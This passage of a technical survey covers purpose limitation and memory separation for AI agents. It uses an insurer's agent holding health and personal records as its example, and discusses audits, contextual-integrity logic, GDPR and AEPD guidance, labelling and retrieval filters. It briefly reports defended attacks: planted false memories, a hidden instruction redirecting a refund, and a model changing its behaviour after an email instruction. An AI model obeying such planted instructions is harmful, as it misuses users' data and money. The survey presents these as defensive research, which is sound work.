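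If the two sets overlap, the audit is inconclusive. In the physician's case, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis 90% of the time. If the log shows he sent such an X-ray to his practice, he broke the rule, because sending it only delayed the diagnosis. In the other 10% of cases, sending it is both the best choice for treatment and the most profitable. The log then fits either motive, and he has what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability".

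They also tested whether people understand purpose this way. In an online survey, 187 participants read four versions of a story about a case worker who sends a patient's record to a specialist, under a policy that allows this only for treatment. When the case worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the policy. When the plan was to cut costs but the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the case worker had not obeyed it. Most people judged the plan and not the outcome. But participants read an explicit statement of the plan, which may have prompted them to think about it. An agent's log wouldn't include such a statement.

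To use the method, an auditor has to list the possible states, estimate the effects of each action, and score how well the action serves the purpose. In experiments with 16,250 states, a single audit took about 4 to 70 minutes on a laptop. An agent whose state includes everything in its context window has vastly more possible states.

The method also assumes perfect planning. Tschantz and colleagues concede that this holds people to unrealistically high standards, and it would hold language models to them too. An agent that checked the same invoice twice by mistake would appear to have a hidden purpose.

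Running the audit on simulated cases and turning the results into a simple rule may be more practical. Tschantz and colleagues tried this for a regional store of medical records. If a patient had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a physician's next case, reading the record in advance was justified only if it would help about 9,700 times as much as studying general medical literature. A hospital could simplify this to a rule against reading the records of patients who are no more likely than average to seek care. The insurer could use the same approach to decide when its agent may open old claims.

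### When a plan uses a piece of information

The definition so far covers actions, such as sending a record, but not an agent that retrieves M1 along with other facts and may or may not take it into account. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) addresses this case by asking how the agent would plan if it didn't know the protected information.

They add observations to the model and group together any that differ only in the protected information. The agent then learns which group it has observed but not which member of the group. The probability of observing group $O$ is

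$$\nu_{\equiv}(a, s')(O) = \sum_{o \in O} \nu(a, s')(o)$$

where $\nu(a, s')(o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ leads to state $s'$. An agent complies if it chooses a plan that is optimal in this reduced model.

In their example, an advertising network has promised not to use gender. One ad scores 9 with women and 3 with men, another scores the reverse, and a neutral ad scores 7 with everyone. If the network looks up a visitor's gender and then shows the better ad, it scores $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ after discounting. If it ignores gender, it can expect only 6 from either targeted ad, so it should show the neutral one.

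For the renewal, M1 would be in the same group as a record that says "takes no medication". Suppose the best price is €200 when the agent doesn't know the customer's medication, but the agent quotes €280. This is evidence that it used M1, although a poor estimate or a different purpose could also explain the price. The auditor has to choose the groups carefully, because groups that hide the medication could still let the agent know that the customer had made a claim.

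The GDPR is stricter than this definition. It counts retrieving and consulting data as processing, so an agent that reads M1 during pricing and still quotes €200 has processed health data for pricing.

### Purpose as context

Contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, starts from the movement of information. Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, expressed part of the theory in logic, with Nissenbaum as a co-author. In simplified form, every message has to satisfy

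$$\text{send}(p_1, p_2, m) \wedge \text{contains}(m, q, t) \rightarrow \Big(\bigvee_i \varphi_i^{+}\Big) \wedge \Big(\bigwedge_j \varphi_j^{-}\Big)$$

Here sender $p_1$ gives recipient $p_2$ a message $m$ that contains information of type $t$ about subject $q$. At least one positive norm $\varphi^+$ must permit the message, and the message must satisfy every negative norm $\varphi^-$. The norms refer to people's roles, the type of information, and past or future events. The references to events express the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information may flow.

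The insurer could write a positive norm for passing health data from claims to pricing:

$$\text{inrole}(p_1, \text{claims}) \wedge \text{inrole}(p_2, \text{pricing}) \wedge \text{inrole}(q, \text{customer}) \wedge t = \text{health} \wedge \big(\neg\text{withdraw}(q) \;\mathcal{S}\; \text{consent}(q)\big)$$

The operator $\mathcal{S}$ means "since", so the last condition holds if the customer has consented and has not withdrawn consent since. If she never consented and no other norm permits the flow, M1 can't go to pricing. Barth and colleagues found that the logic can express many of the privacy rules in US laws on health, finance and children's data. They also showed that standard procedures for this kind of logic can answer several questions about compliance.

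The logic doesn't fit an agent well. It checks messages between parties, but the insurer has one agent in four roles, and no one sends a message when a claims record turns up in a pricing task. The insurer would have to treat each task as a separate role, and each read from memory as a message from the role that stored the record. The recipient's role would then be the same as the task's purpose, which someone would still have to declare.

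The information also needs a recognisable type. Nissenbaum points out in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that contextual norms don't readily apply to data with no evident meaning, such as bare GPS coordinates. A location the agent saved from a map search wouldn't count as health data unless someone noticed it was the address of a neurology clinic.

Rules that mention a purpose directly are harder still. *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, a set of slides on later work, analyses a HIPAA rule about disclosing records to the police in order to identify someone who has admitted taking part in a violent crime. They class roles, types of data and the order of events as "black-and-white" concepts, and purposes and beliefs as "grey" ones. *Privacy through Accountability* describes an audit algorithm that checks timing conditions automatically, then outputs those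 about purposes and beliefs for someone to check by other means.

### Who declares an agent's purpose

All three definitions need a source for the purpose, whether it is expressed as a tag, a scoring function or a role. Byun and colleagues considered several in their 2004 paper. Users can state a purpose with each request, but this "requires complete trust on the users". An organisation can register each application under one purpose, but this doesn't work for complex applications that need data for several purposes. The system can also infer the purpose from the circumstances. If a shipping employee looks up an address in the shipping application during business hours, the purpose is presumably shipping.

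If a language model tags its own requests, the insurer is trusting the program that the limit is supposed to control. The model could choose the wrong tag by mistake, or because it followed an instruction in an email. Byun and colleagues' 2005 design also checks that the user's role permits the stated purpose, and can restrict a purpose to particular staff between nine and five. But the insurer's agent works in claims, pricing, marketing and fraud, so it would pass the role check for any of them.

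Inferring the purpose from circumstances is more promising. Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard, in *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, infer it from the workflow in which the access occurs. If a request from the claims department starts task T1, the agent's purpose can be "settling a claim" until the task ends. This would be harder for a general assistant whose user changes the subject mid-conversation. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, similarly derive an agent's permissions from the user's authenticated request and treat the model as untrusted.

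Where the purpose comes from matters just as much for the planning definition. If the insurer scored actions by "profit from this customer", settling her claim cheaply, raising her renewal price and selling her a cruise could all belong to one optimal plan.

### A model's stated reasons as evidence

Unlike the physician, a language model often writes out its reasons before it acts. Tschantz and colleagues imagine an auditor who can compel an agent to reveal the model it used for planning, and then checks whether "the agent's story is consistent with its actions". A language model's written reasoning is also a story in this sense, and it doesn't prove what the plan was, because it can be plausible and still leave out something that influenced the decision.

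The reasoning is more useful for finding violations than for ruling them out. If it lists epilepsy as a reason for a higher price, the auditor needs little more evidence. If it mentions only the customer's age and destination, the auditor should test that explanation. Testing is easier with software than with a physician, because the insurer can rerun the task after replacing M1 with "takes no medication".

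The result to look for is noninterference, which means that inputs differing only in protected information lead to the same behaviour:

$$o_1 \equiv o_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{exe}(s, o_1) \equiv \text{exe}(s, o_2)$$

Here $o_1$ and $o_2$ are sequences of observations, and $\text{exe}(s, o)$ is what system $s$ does when it receives $o$. Tschantz and colleagues prove that a system has this property if it follows a plan made in the reduced model.

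Their proof covers deterministic systems. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the insurer would have to run each version many times and compare the prices. A consistent difference would show that M1 affects the prices, whatever reasons the model gave. Finding no difference would be good evidence that M1 has no effect, but not proof, since M1 might matter only for some type of trip that nobody tested.

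### One action, two purposes

Suppose the agent emails the customer to say it has paid her claim, and adds a line about a cruise ship with a good medical centre. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), an early version of the planning paper, notes that a single plan may select actions for different purposes, but in this example a single action, the email, has two purposes.

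In Byun and colleagues' system, each query has one purpose. If the agent tags its read of M1 as "settling a claim", the database allows it, and the cruise offer goes out with the email. The insurer could block the use of M1 in this email by requiring the label to permit every purpose that an action serves, but someone would first have to notice that the email had two purposes.

The result of a planning audit would depend on how the auditor divides the actions. If adding the cruise offer counts as a separate step, it is redundant for settling the claim and the audit flags it. If sending the email counts as one action, the versions with and without the offer may settle the claim equally well, in which case both pass.

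Tschantz and colleagues found a similar gap in their advertising example. A network with two equally good neutral ads could pass the audit while using gender to choose between them, showing one to women and the other to men. They argue that the information can't serve the audited purpose because it doesn't improve the result. That is true, but it won't reassure the customer if the information is used for marketing instead.

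For rules that forbid a purpose, they advise auditors to concentrate on behaviour that no allowed purpose can explain. This is a sensible use of auditors' time, since a suspect could deny any other motive if an allowed purpose explained the behaviour. But it would also miss most actions that serve both an allowed and a forbidden purpose.

The contextual logic might miss the email because it goes to the customer herself, and a norm that lets an insurer write to her about her own health would permit it. If there was a breach, it happened when marketing obtained M1. The logic can detect that only if the insurer has already separated its agent's roles.

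### Permitted use and compatible use

Each definition can be used to check whether a use is permitted. Tschantz and colleagues begin their 2012 paper by quoting the EU's rule against incompatible processing, but they formalise only rules that restrict data to certain purposes and rules that forbid using it for a certain purpose. Neither covers a compatible use, which falls outside the original purpose but may still pass the legal test.

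The distance between two purposes in a tree is a poor measure of their compatibility, because the tree reflects how the insurer organises its work and not necessarily what the customer expected. "Sending documents" and "pricing renewals" are next to each other in that tree, which would make it look fairly safe to price a policy by the customer's address. The scores in the planning model don't measure compatibility either. M1 might make the renewal price much more accurate, but that wouldn't make pricing more compatible with the claim.

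*A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) comes a little closer by adding conditional purposes to the allowed and prohibited ones. The insurer could make M1 available for checking a claim on the condition that M1 came from that claim. This would record a lawyer's answer to T4 more precisely than a simple permission would. The lawyer would still have to weigh the factors first, and the program would only test whether the condition held.

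In contextual integrity, *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* treats a breach of a norm as only a prima facie violation, which somebody must then evaluate. The formula above doesn't include this evaluation. The glossary also uses the term "lacuna" for flows that no norm covers. In *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023) reported progress on enforcing norms and on explaining how a context's purpose justifies them, but found that more work was needed on how contexts form and what determines their purposes.

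Existing norms probably neither permit nor forbid many of an agent's data flows, because there is no settled custom about what a claims assistant may pass to a pricing assistant when both are the same program. The formula blocks any flow that no positive norm permits, so it would block these flows even where a lawyer would find the new use compatible with the original purpose.

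## Labelling and separating memories when they are stored

It is easiest to attach a purpose to information when the agent writes it to memory. At that moment, an insurer's software still has a record that a customer mentioned her epilepsy medication during a claim. A few months later, its memory may contain only the words "takes epilepsy medication".

### What agents write down

In a typical design, a language model picks out facts from the conversation and stores each one as a memory record, often without the user asking. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them on its own. About half (52%) contained psychological insights about the user, and 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. The 28% figure is probably too low, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable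 person, and a memory in someone's account nearly always does.

Most of these memories (84%) were directly grounded in what the user had told ChatGPT. But extraction can change what information means. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an audit of health data in ChatGPT's logs and memory, found that extraction turned users' questions into permanent health traits. Someone who asks once about the side effects of an epilepsy drug could end up with a record that she takes it.

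One remedy is to store less. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Purpose IR*, point out that an agent may need to read much more than it needs to keep. If a user asks whether she has a meeting reminder, the agent might read a notification containing a name, a time, an office location and a phone number, but the answer is just yes or no. In their design, a small language model reads the request without seeing the notification, and proposes what the answer should contain. Ordinary code turns this proposal into a fixed program $P$, and only the program's declared outputs can enter the agent's reusable state. This gives a guarantee:

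$$O_1 \equiv_P O_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Facts}(A(O_1)) = \text{Facts}(A(O_2))$$

Here $A(O)$ is what the agent keeps after observing $O$, and $O_1 \equiv_P O_2$ means the two observations give the same results for everything $P$ needs. This condition applies noninterference to what an agent stores.

The method kept out unauthorised content in 99.6% of 1,200 test cases and preserved what the task needed in 83.3%. The best competing method with similar privacy did both in 55.8% of cases. Understanding the request is harder. On 300 more complex requests, the small model led to the right program 194 times, and a much larger model 288 times.

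The insurer could use this idea to store "treatment covered: yes" in the agent's memory and leave the medication details in the claims file. The insurer would still need a rule about which later tasks may use the stored answer, because Chen and colleagues derive their limit from the user's current request.

### What to attach to a record

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works on persistent memory and related topics, and found that researchers focus more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it. They suggest describing each stored item by six properties. Three relate directly to purpose: where the item came from, who or what may use it, and what permits it to influence an action. The other three are whether it can be changed, whether its effects can be undone, and whether it serves as evidence, a preference or a commitment.

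The AEPD likewise recommends a catalogue of metadata, covering whole files or individual fields. The catalogue would include each item's source, owner and age, and the legal conditions for using it. For the insurer's four records it might look like this:

| Record | Source | About | Health data | Delete | Purpose label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1: epilepsy medication | Claim | Customer | Yes | When the claim can no longer be reopened | Claims, fraud checks |
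| M2: home address | Policy purchase | Customer | No | Some time after the policy ends | Claims, renewal pricing |
| M3: sister's pregnancy | Email attached to the claim | Sister | Yes | As soon as someone notices it | Claims |
| M4: calls after six | Sales call | Customer | No | When she stops being a customer | Renewal pricing, marketing |

The labels cover only the agent's four kinds of work, so they don't include "sending policy documents", the purpose for which M2 was collected. Each label combines the original purpose with any other uses the insurer's lawyers have accepted as compatible. For example, the lawyers let the agent use M4 in renewal pricing because the agent may need to phone the customer about her quote.

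M1's label allows more than the legal analysis behind it supports. "Fraud checks" covers both checking this claim for fraud, which is probably compatible with settling it, and adding her epilepsy to a lasting fraud profile, which probably isn't. The insurer could fix this by adding the claim number to the label.

### Who assigns the label

The developer can assign labels by rule, so that everything the agent learns in the claims workflow gets the label "claims". This is predictable and takes little computation, but it mislabels information when a caller changes the subject. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) uses such rules to track trust. The model proposes what to remember, and the software around it attaches the labels. Statements from the user count as trusted. Once the model has read an outside document, whatever it records during the rest of that session counts as untrusted, is stored with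 a reference to the document and expires after 20 sessions. The same method would have recorded that M3 came from an email.

Users know best what they expect to happen to their information, but few would want to label every sentence. The insurer's customer may not even know that the agent has a memory.

A classifier model can label large numbers of records. In *AIM* (2026), a framework for memory shared by several users and agents, one prompted model extracts facts and another marks each as public or private before storage. The second model is instructed to treat health and financial data as signs that a record is private. It would presumably mark M1 as private. That label would stop other customers from seeing M1 but wouldn't stop the insurer from using it to set her price.

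A classifier also can't determine from the content alone why information was collected. "Takes epilepsy medication" reads the same whether the customer wrote it on a claim or on a renewal form. It makes more sense for software to record the source and collection purpose, and for a classifier to estimate how sensitive the content is. Fixed rules could then derive the label. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) uses a similar split for retrieval, where a model classifies attributes such as whom a memory is about, and a deterministic policy sets what the agent may use the memory for.

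### The Spanish authority's four levels

The AEPD's guidance divides an agent's working memory into four levels:

- **Organisation:** information relevant to all of the insurer's work, such as its rules for writing to customers.
- **Processing activity:** information relevant to one kind of work, such as how to check a hospital invoice.
- **Case:** information about a single matter, such as this customer's claim. M1 belongs here.
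- **User:** the preferences of the person using the agent, such as a claims handler who likes short summaries.

The AEPD accepts compromises between a single repository and full separation by activity, case and user. Controllers already keep a register of their processing activities, so the insurer could take the main divisions from that.

The case level is particularly useful for M1. If the agent can open the case file only while working on that claim, it can check the claim for fraud but can't look up her epilepsy when she buys another policy. The AEPD says that in some kinds of work, dividing memory by client may be a good enough approximation. For the insurer, dividing by client would mix her old claims with her new ones.

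The AEPD also asks whether an agent needs personal data about past customers to handle future cases. The insurer's agent could learn from her claim how a particular hospital itemises its bills and store that lesson at the activity level without her name or diagnosis.

The guidance lists three harms that can follow when one agent does several kinds of work without separate memories. The agent may use too much data about a person by drawing on what the organisation holds for other activities, as when M1 turns up in renewal pricing. It may pass data to outsiders involved in a different activity. For example, if the insurer's marketing task sends customer details to a cruise line, details from a claim could go with them. The agent may also process data about its own users in work unrelated to them.

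Memories stored separately still need deletion dates. The AEPD recommends strict retention periods that differ by category of data. It also suggests regularly expiring unused or outdated entries and deleting credentials the agent no longer needs.

Another option is to switch storage off, by default or at the user's choice. This can be done for a single high-risk subtask, to keep out irrelevant personal data and stop malicious instructions from persisting. The AEPD distinguishes this from prompting the agent to ignore what it has stored, which leaves the data in place. If the insurer had switched storage off while the agent read email attachments and threads, the agent would not have stored M3.

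### Separate stores or labels in one store

The AEPD leaves it to the controller to choose between a physical division, a strict logical division, and a catalogue that the agent searches. They differ in what they prevent and what they cost:

| Design | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate databases with separate logins | A pricing task reading the claims database, even after a faulty search | One agent holds several logins at once | Duplicate records |
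| One database with a partition for each purpose | Ordinary searches across purposes | The software opens the wrong partition | Duplicates, and access rules to maintain |
| One database with a label on each record | Any use outside the label, if software checks every read | A label is wrong, or a read skips the check | A labelling decision for every record |

A record can have several purposes, so separate databases create duplicates. If the insurer kept one database for each of its agent's four kinds of work, it would need two copies each of M1, M2 and M4 and one of M3, making seven copies of four records. When the customer moved house, the insurer would have to correct her address in two places. If she asked it to erase the record of her medication, it would have to find both copies.

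Labels avoid this and can be much more precise, but they don't restrict how a memory is used unless the system enforces them. One test condition in *Ask, Forget, Repair* shows the model each record's label but enforces nothing, which leaves the decision to the model. The AEPD warns against "security theatre", meaning measures that an organisation keeps adding without evidence that they work, and unchecked labels would be a good example.

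A combination would probably suit the insurer best. It could keep health data from claims in a separate database, since a mistake with that data would do the most harm, and label everything else.

### How current assistants divide memory

Consumer assistants mostly separate memory by project, a folder of related chats and files. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* describes two settings. With default memory, chats inside and outside a project can draw on each other on most plans. Enterprise and Edu plans prevent this, but the project can still use the user's saved memories. Project-only memory blocks both the sharing between chats and the use of saved memories. Shared projects always use this setting, but users have to choose it separately for each unshared project, and they can't see a list of what a project remembers.

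Anthropic's *How can I create and manage projects?* says that Claude's projects are less separate by default. In a project, Claude uses that project's memory and the memory from chats outside projects, but not the memory of other projects. What it learns in the project is also available in chats outside projects. A fact could presumably still get from one project to another if a chat outside projects used it and saved it to the general memory. Turning off the "Use account memory" setting keeps the project fully separate. In Anthropic's older memory system, which a small number of organisations still use, projects were separate from the start.

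Anthropic also restricts the types of information Claude stores. *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health, religion and politics unless the user opts in, and never saves some details, including government ID numbers and criminal history. These categories overlap with the GDPR's special categories, but a rule based on type ignores purpose. It would keep M1 out of marketing, but also out of the insurance claim the customer wanted paid.

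OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it. Depending on the plan and region, memory can also draw on connected apps such as Gmail, so an assistant might learn that a user's sister is pregnant. Temporary chats don't create memories.

Microsoft stores Microsoft 365 Copilot's memories in a hidden folder of each user's Exchange mailbox, which keeps users' memories apart but does not separate one user's memories by purpose. Google's *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps* describes notebooks as dedicated spaces, each with a memory of its own sources and chats. Notebooks also sync with NotebookLM, another Google product, and Google mentions no barrier between a notebook and the rest of Gemini's memory.

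Projects are a rough substitute for purposes, because users create them to organise their work. A project called "Trip to Lisbon" might contain a prescription, a bank balance and a complaint about a relative.

Deleting a chat in ChatGPT or Claude doesn't delete the memories that the assistant saved from it. A retention period for chats may therefore leave those memories in place, although some organisations that use Claude can apply one to most memories as well.

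### Regrouping memories inside the prompt

Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a much lighter form of organisation in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. They gave the model all of a user's memories, as many assistants do, but sorted them under headings. A classifier model assigned each memory to one of eleven areas of life, such as health, finance or employment. In a second version the classifier could add its own headings, and in a third it divided each area into subcategories.

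They tried these formats on seven models with *PersistBench*, which has 200 cases where a memory from an unrelated area might influence an answer and 100 where a memory should help. Another language model judged the answers. For comparison, they also tried dropping memories whose similarity to the query was below 0.5.

| Format | Average leakage between areas | Failure to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
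| Plain list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Eleven fixed headings | 5.7 points lower | 24.4% |
| Headings the classifier can add to | 8.8 points lower | 20.7% |
| Similarity threshold | 24.4% | 71.3% |

Subcategories reduced leakage by only 4.2 points. The flexible headings helped every model, most of all DeepSeek V3.2, whose leakage fell from 69% to 55%. This is a good result for such a simple change, especially since the models also made better use of helpful memories. But leakage still occurred in nearly half the cases. The headings worked less well for memories that were ambiguous or belonged to several areas. The test cases also contained at most 16 memories per query on average, far fewer than a long-term user might accumulate.

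Regrouping memories under headings does not isolate them, because the model still reads M1 while it chooses cruise offers. The GDPR counts consulting data as processing, so the insurer would be using health data for marketing even if the offer showed no trace of it. Isolation means that M1 never reaches the model. *What to Admit and How to Present* does this through what it calls "absence, not annotation of absence", dropping excluded memories from the prompt completely.

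The headings also describe subjects and not purposes. M1 would go under "health", and a model pricing travel insurance might well look there first.

### Records that are hard to label

Suppose the customer mentions on a claims call that she is getting divorced. The insurer didn't ask and has no purpose for the information. Labelling it "claims" because it came up on that call would invent a purpose afterwards. If the label were left empty, no task could use the record, so the insurer should not store it. This rule is harder to apply to a general assistant, because users volunteer most of the information it holds.

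Records about other people are a problem even when the label is right. M3's label stops the agent from using the sister's pregnancy in marketing but leaves it available whenever the agent reopens the claim, where it is irrelevant. The sister has rights over this data but probably doesn't know it exists. If she asked for a copy, the insurer could find M3 only if the record named her as the person it was about.

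Assistants store personal details and can pass them on to other people. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested Gemini on tasks that involved sending emails. Gemini disclosed 71% of the remembered attributes to recipients at least once, including family members' names and a mother's maiden name, although none of this information was in the current conversation.

A single record can also mix facts with different labels. Suppose the agent writes: "Takes epilepsy medication; pregnant sister collected her from hospital; prefers calls after six." The cautious approach is to allow only the purposes that all three facts share:

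$$\{\text{claims}, \text{fraud}\} \cap \{\text{claims}\} \cap \{\text{pricing}, \text{marketing}\} = \varnothing$$

No task could then read the record. Allowing every purpose that any of the facts permits would let all four tasks read the whole record. It is better to split the record before storing it. *What to Admit and How to Present* tests two ways of handling mixed memories at retrieval: breaking each one into smaller typed units, and specifying which part the model may use. Some sentences are hard to split. If the customer prefers calls after six because her medication makes her drowsy in the afternoon, the reason is health data, so the agent would have to store the preference without it.

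Finally, nobody can list every legitimate use in advance. M2's label doesn't include fraud checks, so the agent couldn't compare the customer's address with the one on a suspicious invoice. M4's label leaves out claims, so the agent couldn't use that memory when ringing her about her claim, and might call at lunchtime. If the insurer launched a medical helpline next year, no existing record would list it as a purpose, even if the customer would be glad to have her details passed on.

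For this reason the insurer should store the collection purpose, the source and the notice the customer saw along with the label, which records what its lawyers thought when the agent wrote the memory. The lawyers can then assess a new use against the original purpose and update the labels without having to guess why the insurer had the information.

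## Filtering memories by purpose before the model sees them

A retrieval filter runs outside the model and checks purpose labels to decide which memory records may enter the model's context. If the filter keeps M1, the record of the customer's epilepsy medication, out of the context for a renewal quote, the insurer doesn't have to rely on the model to ignore it.

### How the filter works

Each retrieval has four steps:

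1. Fix the task purpose $p$.
2. Restrict the store to records whose purpose label contains $p$.
3. Rank only those records by similarity to the query $q$.
4. Pass the top $k$ to the model.

If $L(m)$ is the purpose label of record $m$, the model receives

$$R(q, p) = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M}_p}{\text{top-}k}\; \cos(q, m), \qquad \mathcal{M}_p = \{m \in \mathcal{M} : p \in L(m)\}$$

With the labels in the insurer's catalogue, the filter gives these results:

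| Task | Records the model may see | Records it never sees |
|---|---|---|
| T1: reopen the claim | M1, M2, M3 | M4 |
| T2: price the renewal | M2, M4 | M1, M3 |
| T3: choose cruise offers | M4 | M1, M2, M3 |
| T4: investigate fraud | M1 | M2, M3, M4 |

If $k$ is five, T2 still gets only two records, because the filter doesn't fill the empty places with forbidden ones. But T1 gets the irrelevant M3, so a purpose filter doesn't enforce data minimisation.

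*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that runs before ranking in this way. Its labels record how much authority a statement has. For example, an agent can report a web page's claim that a product is approved, but can't treat the claim as its user's own policy. In tests with GPT-5.6-terra as the agent's model, attacks that plant false memories succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without a defence. The agent's recall of what users had asked it to remember also rose from 75.9% to 86.3%. With a rival defence that blocked about as many attacks, recall was only 9.6%.

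These labels wouldn't keep M1 out of pricing, though. The customer truthfully described her own health, so her statement has enough authority for any task that concerns her.

In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), an agent may read a document only if the document's classification, access list and scope permit it and the purpose of the request is on a list of allowed purposes. But that list belongs to the agent's profile, not to the document. If the profile allowed both claims and pricing, the agent could read M1 for either purpose, unless the insurer used the scope field to record why it had collected M1.

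### Filtering before or after ranking

Some databases rank records first and remove the forbidden ones afterwards, which is called post-filtering. The order above is pre-filtering. Post-filtering lets the database use a fast approximate index that finds similar records without comparing every one, but it can miss permitted records. In an example from Alibaba Cloud's documentation, the index returns 40 candidates and the filter matches 10% of rows, so only four results remain on average.

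The insurer could do worse than average, because a query about a customer's travel risk would probably bring up her claims records first. If those filled the candidate list, the filter would remove them all and the agent would get nothing, even though permitted records ranked slightly lower.

The database can keep searching until it has enough permitted results or reaches a limit, as pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans* describes. *VADER* (2026) points out that such a search can stop before finding permitted records that are closer to the query. With 1% of records passing the filter, the search effort needed for the same recall varied by a factor of up to 30, depending on the correlation between filter and query. (Recall here is the share of the right records that a search finds.)

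*The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared filtering before the search with filtering after it, using 3,767 queries to a store holding many people's memories. The filter restricted each search to the right person's records. Without it, the first 20 results contained 43.2% of the records needed to answer. Filtering before the search raised this to 53.3%. Retrieving 500 candidates and then filtering them raised it to 53.1%, but required about 58 times as many similarity calculations.

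The insurer is unlikely to need post-filtering for speed. *Benchmarking Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Algorithms on Transformer-based Embedding Vectors* (2025) finds pre-filtering most efficient when few records pass the filter. One customer's permitted records are probably few enough to compare with the query one by one.

Post-filtering can also leak information. If a pricing search for "epilepsy" returns three results instead of the usual five, the agent could infer that the filter removed two. Post-filtering raises a legal problem too, because comparing the content of M1 with a pricing query arguably already processes it for pricing. A pre-filter needs to read only M1's label.

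Even pre-filtering can leak a little if the ranker uses statistics from the whole store. Keyword search gives rare words more weight. If many forbidden claims records mention epilepsy, the word gets less weight, which can change the order of the permitted records. A separate index for each purpose would prevent this. Cosine similarity doesn't have this problem because each score depends only on the query and one record.

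### Where the task purpose comes from

The filter needs a task purpose to work. The application or session can supply it, as in the older database designs, but people use a general chat window for many purposes. In that case, the customer could pick "my claim" or "my renewal" from a menu, or a classifier model could infer the purpose from her request. A classifier suits free conversation but will sometimes choose the wrong purpose.

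A classifier is safer if it can't read text that an attacker might have written. The classifier in *SAFE-Mem* reads only the user's request, so a planted memory can't influence it. In *What to Admit and How to Present*, by contrast, the model that judges the type of task receives all the candidate memories in the same call.

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent such classifications are, using a system that checks tool calls rather than memories. For each call, a language model fills in five attributes, such as whether the user's goal is clear and whether the request justifies the call's arguments. Fixed rules then allow or deny the call. Suppose a user asks for a $1,500 refund to Bob, and a note in the transaction history tells the agent to send the money to Eve. The model should mark Eve as an unjustified recipient, and the rules would block the payment.

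With the model Qwen3-235B, attacks using hidden instructions succeeded in 26.5% of cases without a defence and in none with MetaPermit. But MetaPermit also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 62% to 50%.

The classifications were much less stable. Ma and colleagues ran 50 queries 20 times each on another model, MiniMax-M2.7. All five attributes came out the same every time for only 6% of queries. With the fixed rules, the final decision was the same every time for 42% of queries, compared with 32% when the model made the decision directly. The rules can't detect whether the attributes are correct.

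If the insurer set task purposes this way, M1 might affect a customer's quote on Monday but not on Tuesday. One of MetaPermit's rules partly addresses this. When the user's goal is ambiguous and the risk is high, the rule blocks the call and requires the agent to ask the user what they meant.

Having a model judge each memory from its text, without labels, looks even less reliable. Wang and colleagues tested this on 72 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly excluded 5.9% of the records needed for an answer, and Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly excluded 2.0%. When wrongful exclusions were limited to 1%, GPT-5.6 Sol caught no violations, and no setting for Gemini 3.6 Flash met the limit.

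People also found the task hard. Two annotators agreed almost perfectly on whose memory a record was (0.981 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but barely better than chance on whether a policy prohibited its use (0.083). The sample had few prohibited records, so the second figure is unreliable, but it is still a good reason to have lawyers decide in advance which uses a policy prohibits.

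### Filtering by audience

The best-tested filters of this kind check people instead of purposes. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, considers a personal agent that joins private and group conversations on its owner's behalf. Each record carries an audience, which is everyone who was present when the agent recorded it. The agent may use record $F$ in conversation $C$ only if

$$V(C) \subseteq \text{Aud}(F)$$

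where $V(C)$ is the set of people now present. If Alice and Bob discuss a trip with the agent, it can mention the trip later to Bob alone. If Bob tells it something in private, it can't repeat that to the group. The software reads the list of people from the messaging channel. If the list is missing or inconsistent, the agent gets only public records.

Liu tested the rule on 79 synthetic scenarios, including attempts to pry and to plant false memories. No forbidden fact entered the model's context, and the system used the fallback correctly in all 16 cases designed to test it. As Liu notes, the rule guarantees this result if the software applies it. The study's audit of every route from memory to the model, covering recent messages, long-term summaries and a graph of linked facts, is more informative. The graph's summaries could mix facts from several audiences, so the system withholds them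 from everyone but the owner.

Some real systems fail to filter every route to stored memories. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) found that the memory system AgentMemory failed to keep users' memories separate. A later issue report traced a lack of filtering between agents to a shared search function.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) describes a much larger test, which used 10,000 computer-generated histories of conversations among several people and two separately built memory stores. Forbidden items appeared in 82% of the contexts assembled without the filter and in none of the 200,000 assembled with it.

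The filter also improved recall. The first five results contained 97.2% of the evidence the audience was entitled to see, compared with 67.4% without a filter. Facts about other people took up places in the unfiltered results. On one type of question, unfiltered recall fell from 97.4% to 61.6% as the number of these facts rose from zero to eight, while filtered recall stayed at 97.4%.

Post-filtering did equally well in this test, but it examined 20 candidates and there were never more than eight distractors. With unfiltered retrieval, the model gave a fact about the wrong person in only 7 of 9,984 answers. With filtering, it never did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

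### Adding purpose to the audience check

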